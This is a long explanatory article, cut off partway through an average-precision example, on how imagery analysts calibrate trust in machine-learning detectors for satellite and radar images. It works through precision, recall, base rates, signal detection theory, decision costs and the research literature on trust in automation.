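# How imagery analysts calibrate trust in machine-learning detections

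## Imagery analysts, detectors and trust

Imagery analysts study pictures from satellites and aircraft and report what is on the ground. For most of the profession's history, they started with an unmarked image. Increasingly, a machine-learning model called a detector goes through the image first and draws a box, called a flag, around everything that resembles an aircraft, a ship or a vehicle. The analyst has to decide which flags to accept, which to check, and whether to search the parts of the image that the detector left unmarked. Trust calibration is how closely the analyst's trust in the detector matches what the detector can do.

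### The analyst's task

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) advertises for imagery analysts who can interpret images for military commanders and policymakers, follow the activities of states and armed groups, assess disasters and maintain intelligence databases. Applicants without a relevant degree need four years of experience or an equivalent mix of coursework and experience. Applicants must also be able to tell shades of colour apart and see depth with two eyes.

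The contents of a report depend on the target. NCAP's *NATO Target Reporting Categories*, a guide from a British archive of aerial photographs, lists nineteen kinds of target from a format that NATO designed for Cold War reconnaissance. For an airfield, analysts report whether it is operational, the type, function and number of its aircraft, and the state of the runways, the shelters, the fuel and weapon stores and the defences. For a ship, they report type, role, heading and speed. The work is essentially finding, counting and identifying objects and then writing up the result, and a detector can help with the first three.

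Analysts' time limits vary widely. The NATO rule gave analysts 45 minutes from the moment the reconnaissance aircraft landed. *JP 2-03*, the US military's joint doctrine on geospatial intelligence, allows at most 24 hours for a first look at new imagery, one to seven days for a fuller report, and no fixed limit for long-range studies. An analyst writing a long-range study can recheck every flag on an airfield, which an analyst with 45 minutes may not have time to do.

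### Optical, infrared and radar images

Optical images are the easiest to read because they resemble ordinary photographs, but optical sensors need daylight and a clear sky. Infrared sensors record heat, so they work at night and can reveal signs of recent activity, such as a warm engine. EMSOPEDIA, an online reference on the military use of the electromagnetic spectrum, describes infrared images as less natural to the eye than optical ones, though trained staff can read them without great difficulty.

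Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses and computes an image from the echoes, so it works through cloud, rain and darkness. The image looks like a photograph, but radar places things by their distance from the antenna, so the top of a tall building can appear in front of its base, an effect called layover. Slopes that face the antenna look shorter, others are hidden in shadow, and echoes that bounce off several surfaces can appear in the wrong place. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software for recognising objects in radar images, notes that such effects can make two examples of one object look less alike and two different objects look more alike. *MTSGL* (2025) reports that aircraft outlines blur in radar images and that aircraft tend to appear as scattered bright pieces. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for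 MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) says that seeing the subtle differences between radar images takes "a well-trained and experienced eye".

Those are remarks by people who build recognition software, not measurements of human readers. How these people get labelled data is perhaps better evidence. *SARLANG-1M* (2025), a collection of radar images with text descriptions, treats annotation as work for experts. *M4-SAR* (2025), a set of matched optical and radar images, avoided labelling the radar images directly. Annotators marked bridges, airports and oil tanks on cloud-free optical images, and software transferred the marks to the radar images of the same places.

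The National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale rates images by how much they allow analysts to do. It runs from 0, where nobody can interpret the image, to 9, and each level corresponds to tasks an analyst could perform at that quality. Visible, infrared, radar and multispectral images each have their own version, and IEEE (2022) prints the four side by side. The aircraft tasks below come from the copy in *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

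| Level | Visible light | Infrared | Radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Identify the wing shape of large aircraft | Tell large aircraft from small ones | Detect medium-sized aircraft |
| 4 | Identify large fighters by type | Identify the wing shape of small fighters | Tell large helicopters from medium-sized aeroplanes |
| 5 | Tell a tanker from a similar transport by its refuelling equipment | Tell single-tailed fighters from twin-tailed ones | Count medium-sized helicopters |

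Each sensor has its own scale, so a row shows what the same rating means for different sensors, not how they compare at equal sharpness. Even so, an analyst with a level 4 optical image can name a large fighter, while the radar task at that level is to tell a helicopter from an aeroplane. This matters for trust because an analyst's check of a flag is only as good as their own reading of the image. The detector may not make up for what the analyst can't make out in a radar image. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* warns that developers often start radar models from networks trained on optical images, whose learned features may not fit radar echoes.

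### One image through a detector

In GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, explained that people label objects, the labelled data are used to train a model, and the model is run on new images to produce detections. Labelling is slow. *Computer-on-Watch* (Angelides, 2019), a talk on imagery research at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, gives the example of a model that distinguishes cars from boats, trailers and other car-like things. The model needed 90,963 labelled examples, which would take more than 250 hours to label at ten seconds each.

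When an optical image of an airfield goes through a trained detector, the model produces a box for every place that resembles something in its training data. Each box has a position, a size, a class label such as "aircraft", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. There may be hundreds of boxes, many of them overlapping on the same aircraft, so the software keeps only the highest-scoring box from each cluster. It then hides any box that scores below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the analyst sees a box that scores 0.62 but not one that scores 0.47.

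The analyst sees the detections that score above the threshold, zooms in, and accepts a box, deletes it, corrects its label or adds a box for an object that the detector missed. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if the detector's scores are calibrated, so that about 90% of the detections scored at 0.9 are correct. A blank area may mean that the detector found nothing there, or that it found an aircraft but scored it below the threshold, at 0.47 for example. One remedy is to show the doubtful areas too. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Computer on Watch* describes a prototype that is meant to recognise objects and also highlight uncertain regions for an analyst to examine.

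### Hits, misses and false alarms on one airfield

Suppose there are 20 aircraft on the airfield and the detector shows 20 flags. Eighteen of the flags are on real aircraft, and these are hits. The other two are false alarms, which mark something else, perhaps a fuel truck and a patch of painted tarmac. The two aircraft with no flag are misses. Anywhere with no aircraft and no flag is a correct rejection.

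Two ratios summarise this. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector flags:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms) = 18 / (18 + 2) = 90%

recall = hits / (hits + misses) = 18 / (18 + 2) = 90%

They are equal here only because the number of flags happens to equal the number of aircraft. Changing the threshold makes them differ. The middle row of the table below shows the airfield as described, and the other two rows show what the same detector might produce at a stricter and a looser threshold.

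| Threshold | Flags | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 6 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 26 | 19 | 7 | 1 | 73% | 95% |

All three rows use the same model. If an analyst switches from a strict setting to a loose one, or the software changes the setting without notice, the balance between false alarms and misses changes, and the analyst has reason to treat both flags and blanks differently.

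Neither ratio includes correct rejections, because empty ground has no natural unit and so nobody can count the non-aircraft that the detector rightly ignored. An evaluator could create a unit by cutting the image into, say, 400 squares, but the resulting accuracy figure would be misleading. If each aircraft and each false alarm has a square to itself, there are 378 correct rejections, and the detector is right about 396 of the 400 squares, or 99%. A detector that never marked anything would find no aircraft, yet it would still be right about the 380 squares without aircraft, or 95%.

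Whether a flag counts as correct also depends on what the analyst is looking for. If the detector boxes a fighter and labels it a transport, the flag is a hit for an analyst counting all aircraft, a miss for one looking for fighters, and a false alarm for one looking for transports.

### What the flags are for

The same 18 hits and four errors have different consequences according to what people do with the output.

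Some systems use detections to choose which images an analyst opens. Angelides's diagrams show that analysts once received the whole stream of images, whereas software now sorts and annotates it before they see it. Two misses at the airfield hardly matter here, since a single flag would be enough to bring the image to an analyst's attention. But if the software misses a lone missile launcher in a forest, nobody opens the image and can correct the mistake.

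In a second use, the analyst has the image open and the flags point to places within it. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists this kind of help as an achievement of Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in imagery, which directs analysts to unusual or significant activity. False alarms are fairly easy to deal with here, because the analyst is already looking at the spot and can delete the box. The two unflagged aircraft are harder, because the analyst has to search the unflagged parts of the image to find them.

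Detections can also become numbers that nobody rechecks. Angelides showed a system that answers "How many cars are south of the large building?" by finding the building, selecting the area south of it, finding the cars there and counting them. An error at any step passes into the total. On the airfield, the detector would report the correct total of 20 aircraft, but only because two false alarms offset two misses, and a reader who saw only the total couldn't tell. At the 0.8 threshold it would report 14 aircraft, and at the 0.3 threshold 26.

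Unreviewed machine output is already in circulation. According to Breaking Defense, Whitworth told an audience that NGA labels some intelligence products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and that "no human hands" take part in making or sending them. But he also said that people would still have to verify detections, according to GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*. Both statements can be true if they concern different products, but then readers need to know which kind they have.

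### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that most later work on the subject draws on, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude: a person expects a machine or another person to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and for an analyst it means letting the detector's output settle the decision. Researchers measure trust by asking for ratings and reliance by recording what people accept, reject and recheck.

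Lee and See proposed that beliefs about a machine shape trust, which is an attitude, that trust shapes an intention, and that the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and analysts' confidence in their own ability can interfere with this sequence. An analyst ten minutes from a deadline may accept flags he distrusts, while another may trust the detector completely but recheck every box because her unit's rules require it. A high trust rating is therefore weak evidence of what an analyst will do with the next flag.

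In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021) showed 74 participants, most of them university students, 160 images that a classifier had labelled rightly or wrongly. For each image, participants rated their trust and accepted or rejected the label. The experimenters had cropped and blurred half the images. Trust depended mainly on whether the label was right, but image quality and individual differences also affected it. The results apply only loosely to working analysts, and because the classifier labelled whole images, participants had no areas without boxes to search.

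Over-reliance means accepting the detector's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See used the older words misuse and disuse for closely related failures. Their example of misuse was the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who left a faulty navigation system unchallenged for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse was operators in some paper mills, who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. On the airfield, an analyst over-relies by accepting the fuel truck as an aircraft, or by assuming that an apron with no flags is empty when the detector has missed an aircraft there. The second error is harder to notice because nothing on the screen marks it. An analyst who deletes one of the 18 correct flags under-relies.

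Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. Trust that exceeds the capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. They also define resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is how closely trust is tied to a particular function and moment. An analyst who trusts a detector with 95% precision about as much as one with 60% has poor resolution. An analyst with high specificity might trust a detector to find large transports but not helicopters, and trust it less on a morning when snow covers the runway.

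### Right on average, wrong case by case

A detector's overall precision can hide large differences between types of image. Suppose a detector raises 100 flags, 80 in clear images and 20 in images of snow-covered airfields, and that 78 of the clear-image flags and 12 of the snow flags are correct. An analyst who expects nine flags in ten to be correct matches the overall precision of 90%, but slightly underestimates the detector on clear images (97.5%) and greatly overestimates it on snow (60%).

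The choice of which flags to recheck matters when time is short. Suppose two analysts can each recheck only 20 flags, and a recheck always gives the right answer. An analyst who chooses flags at random will catch two of the ten false alarms on average, while one who rechecks only snow images will catch eight. Both may give the same trust rating and do the same amount of checking, but the first lets through four times as many false alarms on average.

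Matching the acceptance rate to the detector's precision does not solve this either. If 90 of 100 flags are correct, an analyst who accepts 90 looks perfectly calibrated but could have rejected ten correct flags and accepted all ten false alarms. That makes 20 wrong decisions, twice as many as accepting every flag without looking. Trust calibration therefore has to mean a case-by-case match that includes resolution and specificity.

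This also makes high trust a poor target. More trust would save the analyst time on the clear images but let more false alarms through on the snowy ones. In *Trusted Partners*, a study of military AI, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) described how too little trust in a capable system wastes time and leaves the system unused, while too much trust in a limited one leads to over-reliance. They found that defence research had concentrated on building trust into systems through features such as transparency and reliability, with less direct study of the people who use them. They consider these features necessary but not enough by themselves to calibrate anyone's trust.

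People who readily trust automation can still monitor it well. Lee and See cited an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for low scorers, when the automation's reliability stayed constant. Lee and See suggested that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but said this needed more research. A more reliable detector does not necessarily improve every aspect of an analyst's judgement. When Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested 12 expert radar analysts in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, more reliable markings raised both their hits and their false alarms.

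## When accepting a detection is the right decision

Hits and false alarms both rose for Setter and colleagues' radar analysts. This can happen simply because people become readier to report a target, even if they are no better at telling targets from clutter. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions from the 1940s, treats this readiness separately from the ability to tell targets from clutter. Given how serious each kind of mistake would be, the theory shows when an analyst should accept a flag, dismiss it or look again.

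### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose a detector scores each tile of an image for how much it looks like it contains an aircraft. Tiles with aircraft tend to score higher, but the scores overlap, and a fuel truck may outscore an aircraft that is half under a hangar roof. Signal detection theory treats the scores of tiles with and without aircraft as two bell curves of equal width, with the aircraft curve centered on a higher score. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 is guesswork and a d′ of 5 is nearly perfect, according to *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017).

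Moving the detector's threshold up or down the scale doesn't change d′. It changes the hit rate, which is another name for recall, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of empty tiles that get a flag. (This is not the share of flags that are wrong, although the two are easy to confuse.) The two rates are enough to work out the sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A detector that flags 90% of tiles with an aircraft and 2% of tiles without one has a d′ of 1.28 + 2.05, or about 3.3. The table shows the theory's predictions for the same detector at two other thresholds.

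| Threshold | Tiles with aircraft that get a flag | Empty tiles that get a flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 60% | 0.1% |
| Middle | 90% | 2% |
| Loose | 98% | 10% |

Plotting these pairs for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold moves the detector along this curve, with fewer misses but more false alarms, or the reverse. Only a better detector or a better image can reduce both. Real scores may not form two equal bell curves, so an evaluator would still have to measure the values in the strict and loose rows.

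### The same flag in two places

To judge the chance that a flag is right, an analyst needs to know the base rate, which is how often tiles in that place hold an aircraft. The hit rate alone is not enough. For example, an analyst might run the detector at its middle threshold over a busy airfield, where 30% of tiles hold an aircraft, and over a stretch of desert, where 0.1% do.

| | Airfield | Desert |
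| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiles examined | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Tiles with an aircraft | 300 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 270 | 90 |
| False alarms | 14 | 1,998 |
| Misses | 30 | 10 |
| Correct blanks | 686 | 97,902 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 270/284 = 95% | 90/2,088 = 4.3% |
| Chance that a blank hides an aircraft | 30/716 = 4.2% | 10/97,912 = 0.01% |

A flag from the same detector is almost certainly right on the airfield but almost certainly wrong in the desert. The desert has so many empty tiles that false flags on 2% of them far outnumber the 90 correct ones.

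Bayes' rule gives the same answers without the counting. The odds of an aircraft after the detector's output equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that output is when an aircraft is present than when it is absent. The ratio is 90%/2%, or 45, for a flag and 10%/98%, or about 0.1, for a blank. On the airfield the odds start at 3 to 7, and a flag raises them to about 19 to 1. In the desert they start at 1 to 999, and a flag raises them only to about 1 to 22. The break-even base rate, at which a flag is as likely to be right as wrong, is 1 tile in 46.

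An analyst needs one level of trust for the detector's flags and another for the areas it leaves blank, and has to reset both when moving to a different place. An analyst who learned the job on airfields and trusted flags just as much in the desert would be wrong about 19 flags in 20.

A blank in the desert, where the detector marks nothing, is right 9,999 times in 10,000 because aircraft are rare there. The detector still misses one desert aircraft in ten, the same rate as on the airfield. If an analyst is tasked with finding the one aircraft in the desert, there is a 10% chance that the detector left it unmarked. The 90% and 2% rates would also vary in practice, since desert and tarmac look different and a detector trained mostly on one may do worse on the other.

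### What the costs imply

A flag can deserve a place in the report even if it is probably wrong, because leaving out a real aircraft may be much worse than reporting one that isn't there. Let p be the probability of an aircraft, C_miss the cost of leaving out a real one and C_FA the cost of a false alarm. Each cost is the difference between getting that case wrong and getting it right. Reporting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and leaving the object out has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Reporting is the better choice when

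p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the analyst should report any detection that is more likely than not to be correct. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1/11, or about 9%. An airfield flag, at 95%, is far above that threshold. A desert flag, at 4.3%, is below it, so an analyst with no other evidence should leave it out. A miss would have to be more than 22 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify reporting the desert flag on its own.

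The rule also applies to the detector's own threshold when nobody will review the flags. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) show that the detector should flag a tile when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds the odds against an aircraft multiplied by C_FA/C_miss. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold is 7/3 × 1/10, or 0.23, on the airfield and 999 × 1/10, or about 100, in the desert. For a detector with a d′ of 3.3, the best airfield threshold flags about 98% of tiles with aircraft and 11% of empty ones, which is close to the loose row of the threshold table. The best desert threshold flags about 61% and 0.1%, close to the strict row, so one factory setting can't suit both places.

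The hard part in practice is judging how bad a missed launcher is compared with a wasted alert. An analyst can count aircraft tiles, but commanders may never have stated this judgement. The rule can still be used to infer the weighting implied by an analyst's behaviour. Someone who reports every flag in the desert is acting as though a miss were at least 22 times as bad as a false alarm.

### When a check pays

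Analysts can usually do something other than accept or dismiss, which is to zoom in, open an older image or ask a colleague. Suppose a check costs k and always gives the right answer. It pays when k is smaller than the expected cost of the better of the two immediate choices, which is to say when

k / C_miss < p < 1 − k / C_FA

The table treats a miss as 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and a check as one-fifth as bad. With those weights, checking a detection is worthwhile when the probability that it is real is between 2% and 80%. Above 80%, the analyst is already sure enough to accept the detection without checking, and below 2%, sure enough to reject it.

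| | Chance of an aircraft | Expected cost of reporting one | Expected cost of leaving it out | Cheapest choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airfield flag | 95% | 0.05 | 9.5 | Report |
| Airfield blank | 4.2% | 0.96 | 0.42 | Check, at 0.2 |
| Desert flag | 4.3% | 0.96 | 0.43 | Check, at 0.2 |
| Desert blank | 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.001 | Leave out |

On the airfield, the analyst should accept the detections and spend the time searching the areas the model left unmarked. This runs against the natural habit of reviewing whatever has a box around it and ignoring the rest. In the desert, the analyst should instead spend the time checking the detections and accept that the unmarked areas are empty.

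Time pressure affects whether a detection is worth checking because checking one tile leaves less time for others. If a deadline raises the penalty for checking to 0.5, none of the four cases in the table is worth checking. With these error penalties, checking is never worthwhile when its own penalty exceeds 0.91, even for the most uncertain tile.

Analysts also make mistakes when they check flags. Suppose an analyst recognises 90% of the aircraft and wrongly sees one in 10% of the empty tiles, and that these mistakes are independent of the detector's. Checking a desert flag then has an expected loss of 0.34, made up of 0.20 for the time and 0.14 for the remaining errors. That is still better than the 0.43 for leaving it out. If the image is a blurred radar picture and the analyst's rates are 70% and 20%, the expected loss from checking rises to 0.52, which is worse than leaving the flag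 out.

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, made a similar point about advice in general. In their example, which uses assumed numbers, an aid is right 70% of the time and a person working alone is right 60% of the time. The person evaluates all of the aid's advice and accepts half of it, but can't tell good advice from bad. Evaluating the advice also takes time, so the person is right in only 40% of the cases where they reject it. Together, the person and the aid are right in 55% of cases (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40%), which is worse than either alone.

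Some ability to tell good advice from bad helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. If the person accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, the pair reaches 66% accuracy. That beats the person alone but not the aid alone, so accepting everything would have been better. In another example, the person accepts 90% of the good advice and 10% of the bad, and the pair reaches 68% accuracy even though the aid is right only 55% of the time. Careful thought about each flag therefore helps only when the analyst can see something that separates the bad flags from the good ones.

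### Combining two imperfect observers

A check that replaces the detector's verdict throws away what the detector knew. The ideal is to combine both. Suppose the analyst has a d′ of 1.5 and the detector has a d′ of 2.0, and that their errors are independent, meaning that the aircraft one of them overlooks are no harder than average for the other, and likewise for the empty tiles that fool them. Give each observer's impression of a tile a score, multiply it by that observer's d′, and add the two. The peaks of the combined bell curves are 1.5² + 2.0² = 6.25 apart, and their standard deviation is √6.25 = 2.5. Dividing one by the other gives the combined sensitivity:

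d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²) = √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5

The team outperforms its better member, and no other way of combining the same two observers does as well. Bartlett and McCarley describe seven models of combining observers, and the table applies them to this pair, assuming that half the tiles hold an aircraft and that neither observer leans towards yes or no.

| Method of combining | Team's d′ |
| --- | --- |
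| Add the two scores, each weighted by the observer's sensitivity | 2.5 |
| Add the two scores with equal weights | 2.5 |
| Analyst demands less evidence after a flag and more after a blank | 2.3 |
| Report an aircraft if either observer sees one | 2.2 |
| Always follow the better observer | 2.0 |
| Follow the detector at random in 84% of cases, to match its accuracy | 1.9 |
| Toss a coin whenever the two disagree | 1.7 |

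The bottom two methods are worse than using the detector alone, and the people in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments performed closest to the two least efficient models. Equal weights do nearly as well as ideal ones here (2.47 against 2.50), but only because the analyst and the detector have similar d′ values. If the analyst had a d′ of 0.5 and the detector 3.0, equal weights would again give about 2.5, which is worse than the detector alone.

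Most analysts can use only the third method, because a plain box doesn't show whether the score barely cleared the threshold or cleared it easily. The analyst looks at the tile, but requires less evidence to report an object if the tile is flagged and more if it isn't. In an example from Meyer and Kuchar, the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1, signals are present half the time, and a false alarm costs half as much as a miss. The person's ideal cutoff is measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the peaks of the noise and signal distributions, and a lower cutoff means less evidence is needed. It is −0.69 without an aid, −1.32 after an alert and 0.31 when the aid gives no alert.

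They also found that a simple formula approximates the best that a person can do with a yes-or-no aid:

d′ ≈ √(d′₁² + d′₂² − 0.3 × d′₁ × d′₂)

Two observers who each have a d′ of 1 reach about 1.3 together, but could have reached 1.4 using the full scores. When one partner is much better, the other adds almost nothing. For example, a person with a d′ of 1 raises an aid with a d′ of 2 only to about 2.06.

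These calculations also give trust calibration a precise meaning. Meyer and Kuchar divided the gap between the two cutoffs a person uses by the gap the person should use. A ratio of 1 is the right amount of trust, a higher ratio is too much and a lower ratio is too little. Too much trust moves the team's performance towards that of the aid alone, and too little moves it towards that of the person alone. This does little harm when the person and the aid are about equally good, but when one is much better, even a small error in trust can leave the team worse off than its better member. An analyst with a weak detector loses little by ignoring it and can lose a lot by following it, while with a very strong detector the main risk is overruling it.

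Independence is the shakiest assumption in all of this. The analyst and the detector usually look at the same pixels. Camouflage, haze and a decoy that looks like a fighter can fool both, and then the analyst's agreement adds less than it seems to. If r is the correlation between the two observers' errors, the best possible combination becomes

d′ = √((d′₁² + d′₂² − 2r × d′₁ × d′₂) / (1 − r²))

If the analyst's sensitivity is 1.5 and the detector's is 2.0, a correlation of 0.25 lowers their combined sensitivity from 2.5 to about 2.25, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 2.1. At 0.75 it is 2.0, so the analyst adds nothing to the detector. For this reason, Lehner and colleagues suspected that building aids to imitate human experts might be a mistake. An imagery analyst who checks a flag against a radar picture of the same spot, or against last week's image, is likely to get more independent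 evidence than one who looks more closely at the image the detector has already processed.

### Trust against self-confidence

The ideal rule requires hit rates, base rates, correlations and the consequences of errors, and nobody works these out in their head for each flag. Psychologists have proposed simpler accounts of what people do instead. In the best known, Lee and Moray (1994) argued that people hand a task to the machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own ability, and otherwise do it themselves.

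The idea grew out of four experiments in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), which used a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run each of three controllers automatically or by hand, and they rated their trust and self-confidence as they worked. A model based on those ratings and each operator's fixed leaning toward automatic or manual control explained 61% to 87% of the variation in their use of automatic control. Those leanings matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

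The theory describes analysts choosing between their own judgment and the detector's, whereas the ideal rule combines the two. A plant operator has to choose because a pump runs either automatically or by hand, but an analyst can use both opinions of the same tile. Comparing trust with self-confidence and following whichever is stronger is the "always follow the better observer" method, which reaches a d′ of 2.0 in the example above, compared with 2.5 for combining the opinions. It reaches 2.0 only if the analyst's feelings of trust and self-confidence are accurate. An analyst with a d′ of 1.5 who is wrongly more confident in their own judgment than in the detector's will side with the worse observer every time.

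The comparison also leaves out costs and base rates. An analyst might be right to ignore the detector's desert flags even if he trusts it more than himself, or to report a doubtful launcher even if he trusts himself more. The ideal rule also has no term for the fixed leanings toward or against machines that Lee found. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, a thesis, cites a small body of research in which trust and self-confidence affected people's decision to switch automation on but the automation's accuracy did not.

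Trust also differs from the ideal rule in its timing. In Lee's plant, a fault affected trust over several trials. If an analyst already knows that a detector makes 2% false alarms, one more false alarm should not change their trust. If snow fell overnight, their trust should change before the first error appears. An analyst whose trust follows recent experience will tend to overreact in the first case and adjust too late in the second. Operators did monitor the automation more often when they distrusted it, which roughly fits the ideal rule for checking, provided that the distrust is deserved.

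Choosing between one's own judgment and the machine's works much better when the choice is made case by case. Lehner and colleagues gave an example in which a person is right 60% of the time and an aid 70%. Before each problem, the person decides whether to tackle it alone or use the aid's answer, and correctly predicts 70% of the time whether he or she would succeed. If the decision takes no time and the aid's errors are independent of the person's, the pair is right 74% of the time. To choose this way, an analyst would need to estimate her competence at each kind of case rather than rely on general self-confidence. She might know, for example, that she is good at identifying transports in clear images but poor at identifying helicopters in radar images.

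### Following flags and relying on blanks

Lee and Moray's account gives each machine one level of trust. Joachim Meyer suggested that there are two, in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when there is an alert, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is none. For an analyst, compliance means acting on the model's flags, and reliance means taking no action where it flags nothing. Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, to cover both.

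This theory is much closer to Bayes' rule, because flags and blanks are wrong for largely separate reasons. If the detector's hit rate on the airfield falls from 90% to 70%, the chance that a blank contains an aircraft rises from 4% to 12%, while the chance that a flag is right falls only from 95% to 94%. If the hit rate stays at 90% but the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 20%, the chance that a flag is right falls from 95% to 66%, while the chance that a blank contains an aircraft rises only from 4% to 5%. An ideal analyst would therefore search the blanks more when misses increase and doubt the flags more when false alarms increase.

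In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) looked for this pattern by tracking the eyes of 39 student pilots. The students flew a simulated drone, searched its camera image for targets and watched gauges for system failures. One group had no alarms for the gauges, one had perfect alarms, one had alarms whose errors were mostly false alarms, and one had alarms whose errors were mostly missed failures. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

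Much of what the pilots did fits Meyer's theory. They spent 19% of their time looking at the gauges when the alarms tended to miss failures, compared with 6% when the alarms were perfect, and so had less time for the camera picture. When an alarm that tended to miss failures did sound, they looked at the gauges after about 4 seconds, compared with about 16 seconds for alarms that tended to sound falsely.

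The pilots departed from this pattern in how they treated silence. The false-alarm-prone system caught nearly every failure, so they had little reason to watch the gauges while it was quiet. They still watched them 11% of the time, about as much as the pilots who had no alarms at all (13%). Wickens and colleagues thought that false alarms might have created a general distrust of the system. The evidence was only suggestive, since there were about ten students per group and some differences were near the edge of statistical significance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) examined the question directly, and other experiments have also found that false alarms make people less willing to rely on silence. Someone who doesn't know a detector's error rates could reasonably take a run of false alarms as a sign that it is poor all round, but that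 reasoning doesn't apply to an analyst who has been told the rates.

Trust in one machine can also affect trust in another. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, had 161 students supervise four simulated drones, each with software that labelled vehicles as enemy or friendly. In some conditions, one drone's labels were right 70% of the time and the other three drones' labels were always right. Students who did not know these figures rated all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. Telling students each drone's accuracy and giving them feedback after every answer brought their trust ratings much closer to the drones' actual accuracy, but improved their performance only slightly. For an analyst who sees flags from separate aircraft, ship and vehicle detectors, a series of errors by the vehicle detector could lower trust in the other two.

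## How detector accuracy is measured

To measure an aircraft detector's accuracy, testers typically draw a box around every aircraft in a set of images that the detector did not train on, and software compares their boxes with the detector's. The score depends on the detector, but also on which images the testers chose, what they marked and how closely the boxes had to match.

### Matching boxes to aircraft

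The detector's box almost never coincides exactly with the tester's, so evaluators measure how much the two overlap. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Most evaluators count a flag as a hit if its IoU with a real object is at least 0.5. Two boxes of the same size have an IoU of exactly 0.5 when one is shifted sideways from the other by a third of its width. The software goes through the flags from the highest score to the lowest. Each aircraft can count only once, so a second box on the same aircraft is a false alarm.

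This rule penalises the same error more heavily when the object is small. An aircraft 37 metres long and wide is about 120 pixels across in an image with 0.31-metre pixels. If the detector's box is two pixels too far right and two too low, the IoU is still 0.94. In an image with 3.7-metre pixels, the same aircraft is ten pixels across, and the same two-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.47. The evaluator then records a false alarm and a miss, although the box is on the aircraft. In *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes*, Le Jeune (2023) studied detectors that learn from a few examples and traced their lower scores on aerial images to the number of small objects. He proposed an overlap measure that adapts to an object's size.

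Measured accuracy also depends on how boxes are drawn. Some datasets store a tilted box aligned with the fuselage. Suppose an aircraft with equal length and wingspan points north-east. An upright box drawn around the tilted one has four times the area of an upright box that just touches the nose, tail and wingtips. The IoU between these two upright boxes is 0.25, so a detector trained on one convention fails a test that uses the other. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LEVIRDet*, combined more than 20 public image collections and corrected the shape of 422,634 boxes, mainly because drawing conventions differed between collections. An analyst who only wants to know whether an aircraft is there can ignore most of these differences, though a badly placed box may affect how people judge a flag.

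### Average precision

Precision and recall change with the threshold, so researchers like a single number that covers all thresholds. Suppose an image contains five aircraft and a detector produces six boxes, listed here from highest score to lowest.

| Score | On an aircraft? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | Yes | 100% | 20% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 100% | 40% |
| 0.80 | No | 67% | 40% |
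| 0.70 | Yes | 75% | 60% |
| 0.60 | No | 60% | 60% |
| 0.40 | Yes | 67% | 80% |

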